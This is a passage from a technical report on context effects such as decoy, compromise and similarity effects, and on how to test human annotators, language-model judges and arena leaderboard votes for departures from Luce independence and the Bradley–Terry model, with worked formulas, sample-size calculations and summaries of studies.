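Even when options are described with numbers, recent estimates of the attraction effect are modest. Castillo found a smaller effect than earlier work had suggested. In Molter and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the target 56% of the time when they picked either the target or the competitor, where 50% would mean no effect. Nine of the 40 participants had rates above 70%, so a few people accounted for much of the average effect. The compromise effect was weaker, at 53%, with a margin of error that included 50%.

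The decoy also has little influence when one of the other options is clearly better. Farmer and colleagues used gambles with expected values (average payouts) of 8, 11, 14 or 17. Decoys changed people's choices when the target and competitor had equal expected values or differed by 3, but had no reliable effect at differences of 6 or 9. Most demonstrations use closely matched options, so people lose little by choosing the worse one. But preference data can contain many closely matched pairs, and a consistent shift in those choices would still affect the scores.

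### When the effect disappears or reverses

Some experiments have found *repulsion*, in which the decoy reduces the target's share. This happened when people chose the largest of three rectangles arranged in a triangle, although arranging rectangles in a row had produced attraction.

Rath and colleagues traced much of the inconsistency to decoys that were worse than both other options. For example, a target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The task is to judge area, and the decoy's area is 40, while the other two each have an area of 50. Both are better than the decoy, so neither gains an advantage from it. The decoy looks like a proper one only if the sides are compared, because it is wider than the competitor.

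The researchers designed star-shaped figures in which the decoy was much more clearly inferior to the target than to the competitor. These figures produced an attraction effect even when arranged in a triangle. Rectangles arranged the same way produced no effect on average, although others had reported a reversal.

This suggests having people compare the decoy with each of the other options in pairs before any decoy test. In a good decoy test, the target beats the decoy almost every time, while the competitor beats the decoy about half the time. If the target and competitor are also tied, these results violate the product rule, which would predict a tie between the target and the decoy. Pairwise votes can therefore show that the conditions for an attraction effect are present, but only a choice among all three options can show whether the effect occurs.

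Repulsion can also occur when the extra option is better than the one it resembles. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed choices by 144 people between two gambles, with a third on the screen that they could not pick. People chose the better of the two gambles more often when the third was similar but inferior to it, and less often when the third was similar but superior. A reference answer might likewise make a similar but slightly weaker candidate look worse than it would have on its own.

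### What to expect with written answers

Because answers don't come with a price and a quality rating, annotators have to decide which features to compare, and they may choose different ones depending on the other answers in the list. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) argue that converting every option to a common scale, such as utility, fails to describe many choices, and that choosing has much in common with judging similarity.

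Huber and colleagues expected a worse option to have less effect when options have more attributes, because people would find it harder to notice that it is worse overall. Two independently written answers can differ in accuracy, detail, tone and structure, so one is rarely worse than the other in every respect. The attraction effect is therefore most likely when the extra answer is an obviously damaged copy of another, such as one that stops halfway or adds a plain mistake, and when the original and the competing answer are close in quality.

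Compromise effects seem more likely on features that annotators can see at a glance, such as length. If annotators are choosing between answers of 150 and 500 words, adding a 900-word answer could make the 500-word one look moderate. Huber and colleagues expected range effects to survive in complicated choices, since people can pick up a range from a quick scan. But none of the experiments above tested this with answers, and the compromise effect was already weak with gambles.

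Checkers should look for the similarity effect first. It only requires annotators to treat two answers as substitutes, not to notice that one is worse than another, and near-copies are common among samples from the same model. If annotators split B's votes evenly between B and B2, as with the two buses, the log-odds of A over B rise by 0.69. Two extra copies would triple the odds, a shift of 1.10. Imperfect copies should usually give a shift between zero and these values. An arena vote shows only two answers, so this kind of splitting can't occur within a single vote.

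One reason the shift might be smaller, or even negative, is that annotators may treat agreement as evidence. Someone who doesn't know the product of 17 and 24 may trust 408 more after seeing it in two answers. The combined share of B and B2 helps to detect this. Simple vote-splitting leaves it equal to B's original share, while Luce's formula predicts a specific increase. An increase larger than Luce's formula predicts suggests that the second copy made the first more convincing.

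Second, some of the copies may be visibly worse than the original and act as decoys for it. Huber and colleagues warned that mixing such options with equally good ones would make the similarity effect look smaller than it is. An average shift near zero could therefore come from two opposite effects cancelling out, so results for equally good paraphrases and damaged copies should be reported separately.

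## Testing a judge by adding an option

The basic test for a context effect compares a judge's choices between A and B with and without a third answer in the list. A difference can also come from position bias, random variation between calls, or the quality of the added answer. To separate these causes, a checker can fix the pair, choose the added answer, balance the positions, repeat calls to measure the noise, compute the log-odds shift, and compare it with the shift from a placebo of the same strength.

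### The pair and the added answer

The judge should find A and B close. If A wins almost every time, a third answer can hardly raise its share, and a few stray verdicts can greatly change the estimated odds. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with Flan-T5, an older language model that already chose the more expensive of two products nearly 100% of the time, so a decoy could only lower that product's share.

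Rajput and colleagues measured shifts only on the roughly one quarter of texts where Jev gave at least 5% probability to both the correct label and the most probable wrong label. They identified that wrong label using separate calls, which they excluded from the measurements. If they had used the same calls for both, a label that came second partly by luck would tend to get a lower probability in later calls, and the drop could look like an effect of the added option.

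Different added answers test for different effects.

| Added answer | How to make it | Expected shift in the log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Take an answer to a different question | Zero, unless the judge reacts to a longer list |
| Similar to A | Write another answer that takes A's approach | Negative if there is a similarity effect |
| Similar to B | Write another answer that takes B's approach | Positive if there is a similarity effect |
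| Paraphrase of B | Reword B without changing its content | Zero under Luce independence, +0.69 if it takes half of B's votes and none of A's |
| Dominated by A | Copy A, then remove a necessary step or add a plain mistake | Positive if there is an attraction effect |

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a simpler test, which replaces the third answer with a fourth and checks whether the judge's preference between A and B reverses. Reversals are easy to count, but counting them misses many shifts. If the odds of A over B fall from 4 to 1.5, the judge still picks A more often than B, so the test finds no reversal.

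### Positions and repeated calls

Adding an answer changes which positions the others can occupy, and many judges favour particular positions. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used four older families of open-weight models as judges and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared language models with eight decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of text. All eight decision models changed verdicts after a swap, but the language models from 2026 hardly did.

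A pair of answers has two possible orders and a triple has six. Using all of them puts each answer in each position equally often and puts A before B as often as after it. A shorter test shows the triple only in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each answer then appears once in each position, but A comes before B in two of the three orders. This imbalance largely cancels out if the test compares two triples in the same three orders, but not if it compares a triple with a pair shown in both orders.

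The position of the added option can matter too. When Rajput and colleagues added a label similar to the wrong one, the log-odds of the correct label rose by 0.10 if the new label came last in the list and by 0.18 if it came first. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label raised them by 0.36 in last place and 0.57 in first. A test that always puts the added answer last may therefore understate the effect of adding an answer when the order varies.

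Repeating a request with the options in the same order measures random variation. A judge can be very consistent on this test and still depend heavily on order. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,700 multiple-choice questions to Jev, twelve imitations of it and six language models. Over eight identical requests, the imitations gave the same answer every time on 92 to 100% of questions. But of the questions they had answered correctly in the original order, they got 23 to 64% wrong in at least one of seven later presentations, most of which used a different order.

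Sending a judge the same prompt repeatedly measures what share of its verdicts change when nothing has been added. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this share from the share that change when they alter the prompt. The same subtraction works for an added answer. If adding an answer changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 8%, the excess is 4 percentage points.

For judges that return probabilities, Rajput and colleagues use a squared version. Let Δ be the log-odds shift on one text, and let n₂ and n₃ be the differences in log-odds between two identical runs with two and three options. They compute

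y = Δ² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

for each text and average y over the texts. The subtraction removes, on average, the part of Δ² that comes from noise, and the square root of the average gives the typical size of the real shifts. If Δ were 0.30 and both repeat differences 0.20 on every text, y would be 0.05 and the typical shift about 0.22. The correction is necessary because noise makes shifts look larger when their direction is ignored. In an average that keeps the direction, noise tends to cancel out.

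### From shares to a log-odds shift

The log-odds shift from adding C is

ln[P(A, {A, B, C}) / P(B, {A, B, C})] − ln[P(A, {A, B}) / P(B, {A, B})].

Suppose a judge chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the checker adds a paraphrase of B. Under Luce independence, the paraphrase has the same strength as B, so the three strengths are 60, 40 and 40. Under full substitution, the paraphrase takes half of B's share and none of A's.

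| | A | B | Paraphrase | Odds of A over B | Odds of A over both versions of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Triple, Luce independence | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Triple, full substitution | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The two predictions for the odds of A over B differ by a factor of 2, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in log-odds. The last column provides another check, because the odds of A over the two versions together should halve under Luce independence but stay the same under full substitution.

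If the verdicts come from many prompts, the checker should compute the shift both from the pooled shares and within prompts, since pooling alone can move the odds. A standard way to combine the within-prompt odds is the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. For each prompt, let a and b be the number of times the judge chose A and B with the added answer present, c and d the same counts without it, and n the total of all four. The combined odds ratio is

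(the sum of a·d/n over all prompts) / (the sum of b·c/n over all prompts),

and its logarithm is the within-prompt shift. A prompt on which the judge always picks A contributes zero to both sums, so a very consistent judge may leave only a few prompts that contribute anything.

### A placebo of the same strength

Suppose a judge follows Luce's formula in 80% of its verdicts and picks at random in the rest. When it follows the formula, it chooses A over B 80% of the time. Overall, it chooses A from the pair 74% of the time and B 26%, so the odds of A over B are 2.85 to 1.

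If the checker adds an answer so weak that it is picked only at random, A gets 70.7% and B gets 22.7%. The odds of A over B rise to 3.12, a log-odds shift of +0.09. If the added answer is strong enough to win half of the non-random choices, A gets 38.7% and B gets 14.7%, and the odds fall to 2.64, a log-odds shift of −0.08. Neither shift depends on how similar the added answer is to A or B.

A checker who compared a strong paraphrase with a weak unrelated answer would therefore find a difference even if the judge ignored similarity. The placebo should be an unrelated answer that does about as well against other answers as the paraphrase does. The checker can confirm this in advance with pairwise verdicts.

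### How many verdicts to collect

If a judge gives n independent verdicts on an option set, the variance of the estimated log-odds of A over B is about 1/(n × A's share) + 1/(n × B's share). The variance of the shift in log-odds is the sum of the variances for the two option sets.

Suppose the pair splits 60/40 and the added answer takes 10% of choices, leaving about 54% for A and 36% for B. The variance of the shift is then

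(1/0.60 + 1/0.40 + 1/0.54 + 1/0.36) / n ≈ 8.8/n.

A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.8 standard errors. The number of verdicts needed for each option set is therefore 2.8² × 8.8 divided by the square of the shift. A shift of 0.10, which would raise A's share of the choices between A and B from 60% to 62.4%, requires about 6,900 verdicts per option set.

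Larger shifts take far fewer verdicts to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.30 takes about 770 verdicts per option set, and telling full substitution from Luce independence in the paraphrase test takes about 180.

These figures assume independent verdicts, but verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. If a judge gives five verdicts on each prompt and the correlation between them is 0.5, those five carry as much information about the judge's overall share as 1.7 independent verdicts. Using the same prompts for both option sets recovers part of the loss, because a judge that favours A on a prompt with one set will usually favour it with the other. The checker can get accurate margins of error by resampling whole prompts instead of single verdicts.

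### The Jev study

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues published a study of Jev that used most of these steps. Before taking any measurements, they wrote down five hypotheses and the rules for deciding them, and fixed the texts, the added options and the analysis code. The study took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79.

The texts were 1,000 messages from bank customers, 1,000 other user requests and 500 news articles. The researchers first had Jev choose between the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third option of one of five kinds: a label from an unrelated subject, a random label from the same set, a label similar to the correct one, a label similar to the rival, or a paraphrase of the rival.

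Every kind of added option shifted the odds. On the banking messages and user requests, the typical shift after the noise correction ranged from 0.20 for unrelated labels to 0.52 for paraphrases. Random variation alone would have produced shifts of 0.15 to 0.17.

The result for unrelated labels is the most surprising. Jev gave them at most 0.1% of the probability, yet adding them typically shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Vote splitting cannot explain this, because the unrelated labels took almost nothing from the others. The shifts were at least as large when the researchers gave the labels names like "Option 37" and moved the original text into a description. Jev probably processes the list as a whole, so that each option's score depends on the others, but the researchers did not test this directly.

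The paraphrase result fell between the two predictions.

| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Luce prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Full substitution | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The correct label kept nearly all of its share, as full substitution predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined share, rather than half. The correct label's average log-odds over its rival rose by 0.365, just over half of the 0.69 that full substitution predicts. Its log-odds over the rival and paraphrase combined fell by 0.11, while Luce independence predicts a fall of 0.69.

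The shifts grew with the number of options. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1 can move a reported probability of 0.70 down to about 0.46 or up to about 0.86. Labels from the same subject caused a smaller shift, 0.80 at 255 options. Asking up to 128 other questions in the same call changed the probabilities by less than 0.001 on average.

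Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option nearly eliminated the dependence on other options, but it lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Ties between options do not explain the loss. Even when the researchers counted every tie that included the correct label as a success, accuracy was 78.5% with separate questions, compared with 85.4% for choosing from the list.

The study also shows that passing the test isn't always good. Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each option separately, came close to Luce independence, with typical shifts of 0.01 to 0.03. As a result, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label took a lot of probability from the correct one. The log-odds of the correct label over the two wrong labels combined fell by 0.56, close to the 0.69 that Luce independence requires. Kev-4B also lost more accuracy than Jev as the list grew. On the closely contested texts,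 it fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

The results come from one version of Jev and from short labels, not full-length answers. A language model wrote the paraphrases and checked a sample of the similar labels for any that could also be correct. The researchers estimate that about 15 such labels remained among the contested texts, and these would slightly inflate the shifts for similar labels.

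### Four judges and three answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested language-model judges on full-length answers. Eight models answered 200 prompts from an arena. They included two pairs that differed in version, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two that differed in size, such as Qwen3 14B and 32B. The judges were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. They saw two or three anonymous answers at a time and replied with the letter of the best one, making 138,400 judgments in total.

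In this test, B and B2 are answers from two related models, and A is an answer from an unrelated model. The researchers compared the odds of A over B when the third answer was B2 with the odds when it was a placebo, an answer from another unrelated developer's model. They used pairwise scores from two of the judges to match the placebo's strength to B2's.

Pooled over prompts, the log-odds shift was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so B2 took votes disproportionately from B. All four judges shifted in this direction, by 0.07 to 0.14, although the intervals for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included zero. The shift was also +0.10 with a randomly drawn placebo, and for the two judges not used to match the placebo.

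Within prompts, the average shift was only +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, but the judges differed more. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 both had shifts of +0.12, with intervals above zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a shift of −0.04 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had a shift of −0.10, and both intervals included zero.

Differences between prompts may explain part of the gap between the two results, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between win rates across prompts was 0.35 for versions of one model, 0.27 for different sizes, and 0.09 for unrelated models. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for choosing among answers to a single prompt, and it does not establish whether a typical judge shows any similarity effect.

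When verdicts are correlated, a test needs more of them to reach the same precision. Each judge here gave 9,600 verdicts on triples with a related answer (16 combinations of models, 200 prompts and three orders) and 9,600 on triples with the matched placebo. If each answer won about a third of the time, independent verdicts would have given a margin of error of about ±0.07, but the pooled margin for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about ±0.11.

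The judges saw at most three answers at a time, so this design cannot show how they react to a longer list. A paraphrase test could also produce larger shifts, because an answer and its paraphrase are more alike than two answers from related models.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in an existing dataset where people had rated two to four answers shown on one screen. They treated the highest-rated answer as the choice. The pattern was clear only for two versions of Claude, 2.0 and 2.1, with a shift of +0.40 and a wide interval from 0.08 to 0.69. For different sizes of one model, the estimated shift was −0.03.

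### Decoy tests of language models

The best-known tests of dominated options used older models. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues had several models choose between products described by price and quality. Adding a decoy for the more expensive product raised GPT-4's rate of choosing that product by 38 percentage points. A decoy for the cheaper product raised GPT-4's rate of choosing it by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant. One version of GPT-3.5, given the same kind of prompt, showed almost no effect in either direction.

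Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire one of several candidates. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the second had six years in clinical decision-making and three in patient care. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care, so was worse than the first on both counts but better than the second on patient care.

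Decoys like this raised the favoured candidate's share in six occupations, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer, though moving the decoy had an effect there too. Candidates worse than both of the others had little influence. The attraction effect persisted when the prompt warned against it. The researchers point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a fake second application with weaker qualifications.

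For GPT-4, they took 100 choices in each of six orders, or 600 per option set. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a shift of about 0.3 reliably, so they could have missed smaller effects.

Current models may react differently. Neither the Jev study nor the three-answer experiment included dominated options, and Rajput and colleagues list them as future work. They found that a label similar to the wrong one *helped* the correct label. This contradicts a simple attraction effect, but those similar labels were not clearly worse copies of another label.

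A stronger model may also be susceptible to decoys. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning consistently reduced context effects on choices in the Qwen 3 models. The context was a cue in the prompt about whether a purchase was for pleasure or practical use, not an added option, so this is only indirect evidence about decoys. If decoys are a concern, it is worth running the dominated-answer test on the judge actually in use.

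*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that removing a rarely chosen answer from a survey question repeatedly changed a model's odds between the remaining answers. In its illustration, a question about the importance of family, removing "not at all important" might lower the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds of the first over the second would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

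### Judges who see other agents' answers

A judge may also see answers that it cannot choose, as when several AI agents discuss a question and the judge rates one agent's final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same final answers from 1 to 5, with and without six responses from other agents in view. The researchers wrote those responses to be all correct, all wrong in the same way, or half correct and half wrong.

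The test had to keep the final answer fixed because the responses also influenced the agent that wrote it. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, a classifier scored how strongly each answer supported a wrong claim. The average score was 14% when the agent had seen no other responses and 33% when it had seen six wrong ones.

On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B rated an unchanged answer higher when the other responses were correct and lower when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, perhaps because a correct response made flaws in the rated answer easier to see. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Averaging over a panel of judges could hide these effects, so a checker should report each judge's shift separately.

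Reliable information did help the judges. They gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases without seeing the official answer and in 97.5% after seeing it. But unlike an official answer, other agents' responses may be wrong, and a judge that cannot tell which ones are wrong may become less accurate after reading them.

### Why tests for every violation are so expensive

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that a single test able to reveal any violation of Luce independence needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Ten options can form 1,013 sets of two or more, and twenty can form 1,048,555. The judge might follow Luce's formula in nearly all of these sets and depart from it differently in each of the others, so the test has to account for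 a very large number of possible patterns.

More precisely, even the best possible test needs, in the worst case, a number of choices that grows at least in proportion to the square root of d, the sum of the sizes of all the option sets under study. This leaves out a factor that depends on how the sets overlap. If the study includes every possible set, the bound roughly doubles with every two options added. If it includes only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to the number of options, but as explained earlier, pairs can test only the product rule.

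Economists have developed general tests that seem to take less work. The best-known test, by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, fits the multinomial logit twice, once to the full data and once after deleting one option and everyone who chose it. If Luce independence holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

However, deleting an option from the data doesn't show what people would have chosen without it. Suppose 50 commuters drive, 25 take the blue bus and 25 take the red bus. Deleting the red bus and its passengers leaves 50 drivers and 25 blue-bus passengers, so the odds of driving rather than taking the blue bus are still 2. If the red bus had never existed, the odds in Debreu's example would have been 1, because its passengers would have taken the blue bus. A model with only one score per option gives the same estimates before and after the deletion, so the test can't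 detect the violation. It can detect one only if the model also uses features, such as price or answer length, and the estimated weight of a feature changes.

The test also performs badly when it does have such features. Seshadri and Ugander recount simulations by Fry and Harris, who found that realistic datasets were far too small for the approximations behind this and similar tests. Cheng and Long later found that these tests often rejected independence for data generated by a model that satisfies it, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it for data from models that violate it. Both positive and negative results are therefore hard to interpret.

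### Testing one violation at a time

The exponential bound applies to tests that must catch every possible violation. An added-option test avoids it by checking for a violation specified in advance, such as a paraphrase of B raising the odds of A over B. Detecting a shift of 0.10 takes the same 7,000 verdicts however many other answers exist. Seshadri and Ugander report that Luce made a rough calculation for a pair and a triple in 1959 and also concluded that the comparison would take thousands of choices.

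Testing several kinds of added answer takes more verdicts, but the number is still manageable. The five kinds in the table require six option sets, one pair and five triples. The checker should also use a stricter threshold for each kind, such as 1% instead of 5%, because five tests give five chances for a false alarm. The stricter threshold raises the requirement to about 10,000 verdicts per option set, or 62,000 in all.

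A negative result from a narrow test covers only the kinds of answer the test included. The checker should also report the typical size of the shifts after correcting for noise, in case opposite shifts cancel out in the average.

Failing to detect a shift doesn't prove that the judge is unaffected. To support that conclusion, the checker should choose a tolerable range in advance, such as −0.10 to +0.10, and require the whole 95% interval to fall inside it. In the three-answer experiment, the average within-prompt interval, from −0.03 to 0.09, would have met this standard, but the interval for Claude Haiku 5.5 alone, from −0.25 to 0.06, would not have.

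## Testing arena scores from pairwise votes

Arena visitors see two answers at a time, so their votes can test the product rule but not Luce independence itself. The rule is still worth testing, because the gap between two models' leaderboard scores predicts their win rate only if the rule holds.

Bakshi and colleagues note that *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the best-known arena, assumed one score per model without testing the assumption. The arena more often shows pairs whose votes will make the scores more precise. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), the operator then weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. This stops frequently shown pairs from dominating the fit, but no weighting can make one set of scores match win rates that break the product rule.

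*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) presents a general test of whether pairwise votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. The three tests below are simpler, and two of them also show which kinds of pairs don't fit the model.

### Direct votes and shared opponents

The odds between two models can be estimated from the votes between them or from their votes against the same third models. If Llama 3 70B beats some third model at odds of 3 to 1, and Llama 3 8B beats it at odds of 2 to 1, the product rule gives the 70B model odds of 1.5 to 1 over the 8B, a win rate of 60%.

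To run the test on a whole arena:

1. Drop the ties and compute the log-odds of A over B from their direct votes.
2. For each opponent C that both have faced, subtract the log-odds of B over C from the log-odds of A over C.
3. Average these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bakshi and colleagues required at least three shared opponents.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and fit a line through the origin with the implied log-odds on the horizontal axis and the direct log-odds on the vertical axis.

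Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is 1. A slope above 1 means direct votes are more lopsided than the results against shared opponents imply. The two estimates use different votes, so random errors in one do not carry over to the other.

Bakshi and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes that were not ties, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 Elo points. The margin of error on the direct win rate is about 1 percentage point, so chance in the direct votes does not explain the difference.

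Before looking at any votes, the researchers had used model names and documentation to sort the pairs into four kinds. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions of one model, 1.23 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.10 for models of different generations from one lab. Related models tend to have similar scores, and even unrelated models have a slope slightly above 1 when their scores are close. After adjusting for this, the slopes for the three kinds of related models were, in the same order, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11 higher than for comparable unrelated models, and the intervals for all three differences were above zero.

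### A multiplier for each kind of pair

The same departure can be built into the model with a decisiveness multiplier k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (u(A) − u(B)).

The multiplier k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models, and each kind of related pair gets its own value. The checker fits the scores and multipliers together, then fits plain Bradley–Terry scores, and compares how well the two fits explain the votes. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. Correlated noise and the nested logit both produce this kind of multiplier.

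The kinds must be defined using information other than the votes. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if every pair has its own multiplier, any scores that rank each pair's winner higher can reproduce the votes exactly. Such a model would always fit, so a good fit would not be evidence that it is correct.

| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs, 2024 | Multiplier, 2024 | Multiplier, 2025 |
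|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Same lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

The 2024 figures come from 1.14 million decisive votes, counting only pairs of models with at least 50 decisive votes. The multiplier is larger for more closely related models. The improvement over plain Bradley–Terry is far too large to be due to chance, even after allowing for votes that vary more than independent votes would. The version figure comes from only 17 pairs in 12 model families, but it stays between 1.34 and 1.43 when any one family is left out.

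The 2025 figures, which come from 53 newer models and a thirteenth as many votes, are weaker evidence. Individually, the multipliers are barely distinguishable from 1. Lowering the minimum to 30 votes per pair gives 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which together differ from 1 at p = 0.004. The results are compatible with those from 2024 but too imprecise to show that the effect has stayed the same size. All the votes predate the models of 2026.

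### Ties, launch dates and prompts

Bakshi and colleagues repeated the 2024 analysis in many ways to see whether something other than relatedness could produce the multipliers.

| Analysis of the 2024 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
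| A new score for each model every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The version multiplier depends most on how the analysis treats ties, although it stays above 1 each time. Visitors called 44% of votes between versions a tie, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. When visitors did pick a winner, the results were more lopsided between versions than between unrelated models. Dropping the ties leaves only these more lopsided results.

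The multipliers hardly changed when the researchers gave each model a new score every week, which suggests that timing doesn't explain them. Timing was a plausible explanation because arenas show a new model often after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, while its votes against other models may come from later weeks with different visitors. The researchers also found a multiplier of 0.99 for 387 pairs of unrelated models that had launched within two weeks of each other.

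Differences between prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the 2025 data, the researchers grouped the prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a score for each topic. If the multipliers came from models being good at different topics, this should have shrunk them, but they rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. However, prompts within a topic still differ.

In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive between models whose answers were worded more similarly, with log-odds about 12% larger for each standard deviation of similarity. Once the analysis included wording, knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In a smaller set of 2024 votes, similar formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar wording did, and relatedness still added information. In both sets, similar wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning. This fits the idea that visitors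 compare near-copies on the few details that differ, though related models also resemble each other in ways the researchers did not measure.

Arena operators do not pair models at random, so the researchers also analysed the MultiPref dataset, whose designers compared every pairing of six models about equally often. The multipliers were 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab. With only one or two pairs of each kind, both intervals included 1.

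### The share of cyclic disagreement

The third test needs no information about which models are related. It measures the part of the variation in the votes that no set of scores could reproduce.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in only 55%. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.20. Their sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.20 = 0.61 (from unrounded values), but it would be zero under the product rule. If all three pairs have equal weight, the closest scores spread this excess evenly, moving each log-odds by 0.20, and predict win rates of 55%, 55% and 60%. The squared adjustments sum to 0.124 and the squared original log-odds to 0.369, so the *cyclic share* is 0.124/0.369, or 34%.

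Random variation produces some cyclic share even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The checker therefore has to simulate votes:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes.
2. Use those scores to simulate new votes, with the same number for each pair as in the real data.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated votes, and repeat a few thousand times.
4. Count how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

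Xing ran this test on 57,477 arena votes. Dropping ties and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in the 2,000 simulations (p = 0.008). The p-value was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a minimum of 200. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result, raising the p-value to 0.06.

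The votes therefore break the product rule, but only slightly. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with the 1 bit carried by the outcome of an evenly split vote. No single loop of three models stood out. Some of the largest departures involved closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4 together with Claude 2.1, but Xing attaches no significance to this. A test for every kind of loop at once has little power to detect a particular cause, so the multiplier test is better for near-copies.

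### Counting cycles of three

A simpler test is to count cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, found 393 such cycles among 57 arena models with 244,978 match-ups. That is about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible sets of three models. If some pairs of models had no votes, the share is higher among the sets in which every pair had votes.

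Their significance test compares this number with the number expected from random judging, which is a quarter of all triples, or about 7,300. A count far below that shows that visitors were not voting at random, but it does not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits, because votes can break the product rule in every triple without containing a cycle, as in the 60%, 60% and 55% example.

Cycles can also appear by chance when models are closely matched. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven small sets of models that generate text, images or video, and finds cycles in four of them, but gives no significance tests. One cycle is among three image generators, with win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. Another involves Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A third, among three weak early chatbots, also appears in *Evaluating Agents using Social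 Choice Theory* (2023), but both papers used the same early arena data, so the second finding is not a replication.

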